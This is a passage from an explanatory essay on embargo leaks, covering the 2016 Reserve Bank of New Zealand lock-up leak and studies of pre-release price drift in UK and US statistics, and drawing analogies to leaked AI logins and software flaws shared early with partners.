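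AI companies also use embargoes for product launches, and partners sometimes publish early. In August 2025, Microsoft's GitHub briefly published a post describing OpenAI's GPT-5 hours before the launch. No penalty became public. The post did OpenAI little harm because the model was about to be released to everyone, and OpenAI had good reason to protect its relationship with Microsoft.

### One email from a locked room

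Central banks have more to lose from an early story than journals do, because traders can profit from it. Until 2016 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand let reporters read its interest rate decisions before their release in a "lock-up", a room where they could prepare stories but had to keep the contents to themselves until 9 a.m. On March 10 that year, the bank unexpectedly cut its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 2.25%.

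Shortly before 8 a.m., a reporter for Newshub, the broadcaster MediaWorks's news operation, emailed a draft story to colleagues from inside the room, using a laptop and a mobile data card. Another employee reportedly overheard the colleagues discussing it and at 8:04 emailed the news to Michael Reddell, an economics blogger and former bank employee. Reddell told the bank at 9:08, after the official announcement. The accounting firm Deloitte sets out this sequence in its report on the leak, *March 2016 OCR announcement* (2016).

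The reporter seems to have wanted to get a story ready, not to make money, and the bank found no evidence that the leak had moved the market. But the bank learned of the leak only because an outsider heard the news and chose to report the leak. Deloitte then contacted the journalists who had been in the room. MediaWorks, the reporter's employer, held the decisive evidence, as an employer does when an employee shares an AI login. It searched its own email and, on April 5, almost four weeks after the leak, admitted that its reporter was the source.

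On April 14 the bank ended lock-ups for all journalists and financial analysts, including those who had followed the rules for years. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank takes action after investigation confirms leak* (2016) announced no separate penalty for MediaWorks. RNZ (2016), the public broadcaster, reported that the bank barred the company from its press conferences only in May, until further notice. A columnist at the NZ Herald understood that one relatively junior employee had left MediaWorks, but this doesn't establish that the company dismissed the reporter.

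Other newsrooms argued that MediaWorks alone should lose access. According to RNZ's *Locked out of lock ups* (2016), they were also angry at the company, and one journalist called it a "cowboy" organization that had destroyed 18 years of trust. Such anger might help a collective sanction deter leaks, since future offenders would have to face their colleagues. But the sanction also removed the access that gave reporters a reason to follow the rules. When the bank next announced a rate, Newshub's first tweet was wrong by a factor of 100. The New Zealand Treasury kept its early briefing on the government budget but warned journalists that future invitations would depend on their conduct.

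The bank reconsidered, commissioning a security review, also from Deloitte, but decided in August to keep the lock-ups closed. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *New Reserve Bank procedures for policy releases* (2016) explained that no option was completely failsafe and that new technology would gradually weaken any controls. New Zealand had been one of only a few countries whose central bank gave the media interest rate decisions this way, so the bank could stop with little harm to itself. In place of the lock-ups, it published the documents for everyone at 9 a.m. and held a press conference an hour later.

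The security review also encouraged the bank to seek criminal penalties for early disclosure. Reddell objected in *Let’s not give even more statutory powers to the Reserve Bank*, a post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, that a body sharing its own plans could set out the recipients' duties in a contract. But the bank could have claimed little under a contract. Its clearest loss was the fee for Deloitte's first inquiry, which Reddell put at NZ$58,952 before tax. MediaWorks could probably have paid that, though no claim is publicly known. That sum would hardly compensate for the risk that somebody might have traded on the decision in the hour before its release.

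Nobody established whether reporters had leaked from the room before, though Reddell wrote that even the bank's lawyer had suggested they had. One known leak in 18 years could mean that the promise worked very well, or that people who received earlier leaks kept quiet.

### Leaks that only prices reveal

If traders know a figure before its release, their trades should move prices early, in the direction the figure justifies. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, looked for this movement, called drift, in Britain. Ministers, their advisers and other officials there used to receive economic statistics up to 24 hours before the public. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Bank of England ended this early access in July 2017, with rare exceptions, so the researchers could compare the same reports before and after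 the change.

Markets react to the part of a report that people didn't expect. The researchers therefore measured each report's surprise:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past surprises

Suppose forecasters expect retail sales to grow by 0.3% and typically miss by 0.6 points. If sales actually grow by 0.9%, the surprise is +1. The researchers estimated how much a surprise of that size moved the pound against the dollar, in five-minute steps from 90 minutes before the release to five minutes after. They counted the last five seconds before a release as part of the reaction, so that an accidental early publication wouldn't look like a leak.

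Before the change, a retail sales surprise of +1 raised the pound by about 0.22% in total, including about 0.10 points before the figure was published. Four ONS reports moved the currency: retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and gross domestic product (GDP). For all except GDP, the pound drifted before publication, most clearly in the last half hour, and this early drift made up 42% of the total movement on average. Someone who knew the retail sales figure in advance and bought £10 million of sterling would have made roughly £22,000 on a surprise of +1, before trading costs.

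After officials lost early access, the drift shrank by about 94% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The reaction at release grew by 32%, as expected if fewer people already knew the news. If all of the early movement had shifted to release time, the reaction at release would have grown by about 72% for the three reports with drift, because it had previously made up 58% of the total. GDP had no drift to shift, which would lower the average increase, and markets were also reacting less to other economic news in those years.

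Several comparisons make a coincidence less likely. Two private surveys of purchasing managers also moved the pound, but officials didn't receive them early, and the pound showed no drift ahead of them before 2017. After July 2017, the pound reacted less to those surveys and more to the ONS reports. Its reaction to American reports also fell, by about 60%. The researchers found no sign that the Brexit referendum of June 2016 had changed either the drift or the reaction at release. However, the data include only about 30 releases of each report after the change, so the researchers had to pool the reports to measure its effect.

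Kurov and colleagues say their results suggest leakage but don't prove it. Some traders forecast better than others, perhaps by using satellite images or private sales data, and their trades could also move prices early. But those traders would have had no obvious reason to stop in July 2017. *Documenting information leakages*, a page from Sancetta's university, Royal Holloway, states that only leaks could explain the price movements. The study doesn't support that much certainty, though leakage seems the best explanation for Britain.

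### Rules without a known offender

A 2008 order limited British recipients' early access to market-sensitive figures to 24 hours and forbade them to pass on even a hint of whether the numbers were good or bad. It doesn't appear to set any fine. The main sanctions seem to have been losing access and facing discipline at work. Trading on the figures could also be illegal, depending on the market. Kurov and colleagues note that Britain's financial regulator would pursue insider trading in stock and government bond futures, but that the foreign exchange market was unregulated. A leaker's friend could therefore trade currencies instead.

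The list of recipients had also grown. Between 2006 and 2009, ten or eleven people saw the GDP figures early. By 2015 there were around 50, and according to one report more than 100 people could see some statistics a day ahead. GDP was the one important ONS report without drift, so the number of recipients can't be the whole explanation. But a longer list makes a leak harder to attribute, because an early price move doesn't show which recipient was responsible.

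The response to a breach can be mild even when investigators know where the information went. In a later case, an unauthorized person at the Department for Work and Pensions shared employment and wage figures with up to 300 people over a social media network before publication. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, wrote to the department that it was "deeply concerned" and expected it to review its processes, according to City A.M.'s *UK Statistics Authority blasts market-moving data leak*, but it did not threaten a fine in the letter.

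The American evidence is weaker because no single reform allows a before-and-after comparison. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) used stock and government bond futures prices to examine 30 reports from January 2008 to March 2014. Twenty of the reports moved markets, and for nine of those, prices began to drift about half an hour before release. This drift made up about 40% of the total price movement. It tended to be stronger when organizations emailed figures to journalists and only asked them not to share them than when everyone got the figures at once.

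This pattern fits leakage, but it could also arise if organizations that guard their figures loosely publish figures that are easier to predict. Kurov and colleagues tested this explanation and found that private data could forecast some of the surprises. They concluded that leaks and better forecasting may both contribute. In an earlier draft, they flagged seven reports and estimated that early traders had made more than $160 million over about six years, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That total would include the profits of honest traders who forecast well.

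Two of the seven reports came from the National Association of Realtors, an American trade group, which emailed one of them to journalists under embargo. The group told the newspaper that media organizations faced penalties for publishing early. Early publication is easy to detect and punish, but if a journalist did leak that report to a trader, the penalty was aimed at the wrong act, because a trader who pays for a figure wants it kept out of the news.

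### Which of these leaks resemble AI leaks?

A science reporter who breaks an embargo usually does so by accident or to be first, and the published story identifies the reporter. Some AI leakers can also be identified from what they release, including the Sora artists and perhaps a security researcher who wants credit for an exploit. The developer can then exclude them at once.

Someone who sells a login or an unpublished flaw is closer to the suspected leakers of statistics, because the buyer's advantage lasts only while nobody else knows. But a sold login is easier to trace than a leaked statistic, because the developer or its cloud partner can log its use.

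| Leak | Likely motive | How it comes to light | Can the source name the leaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early science story | Being first, or a mistake | Competitors read it | Usually at once |
| New Zealand rate decision | Preparing a story | An outsider reported it | Yes, with the employer's help |
| UK statistics | Probably trading profit | Prices moved early | No |
| Shared AI login | Showing off, helping a friend, or money | Usage logs or an informant | Often the account, less often the person |
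| Secretly sold software flaw | Money, or service to a government | Attacks before the patch, if anyone notices them | Rarely |

A developer could apply the economists' method to flaws by checking whether attackers exploit a flaw before its patch more often when partners received early notice than when they didn't. The comparison could mislead, because partners are most likely to hear early about the worst flaws, which attackers also search for hardest. Randomizing when partners receive notice, within a range that is safe for defenders, would make the result more convincing. Attackers exploit few flaws before a patch, so collecting enough cases might take years.

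Even a clear result would show only that somebody in the group was leaking. The developer would then have to choose, as the ONS did, between tolerating the leaks and taking early access away from people who had probably done nothing wrong. The ONS could be strict because most officials needed the figures early only to brief ministers. It kept an exception for people who had to act on them, such as a few Bank of England staff when inflation figures were due shortly before an interest rate decision. Many vetted AI users would qualify for a similar exception, such as companies that maintain browsers and need to learn about flaws in order to patch them.
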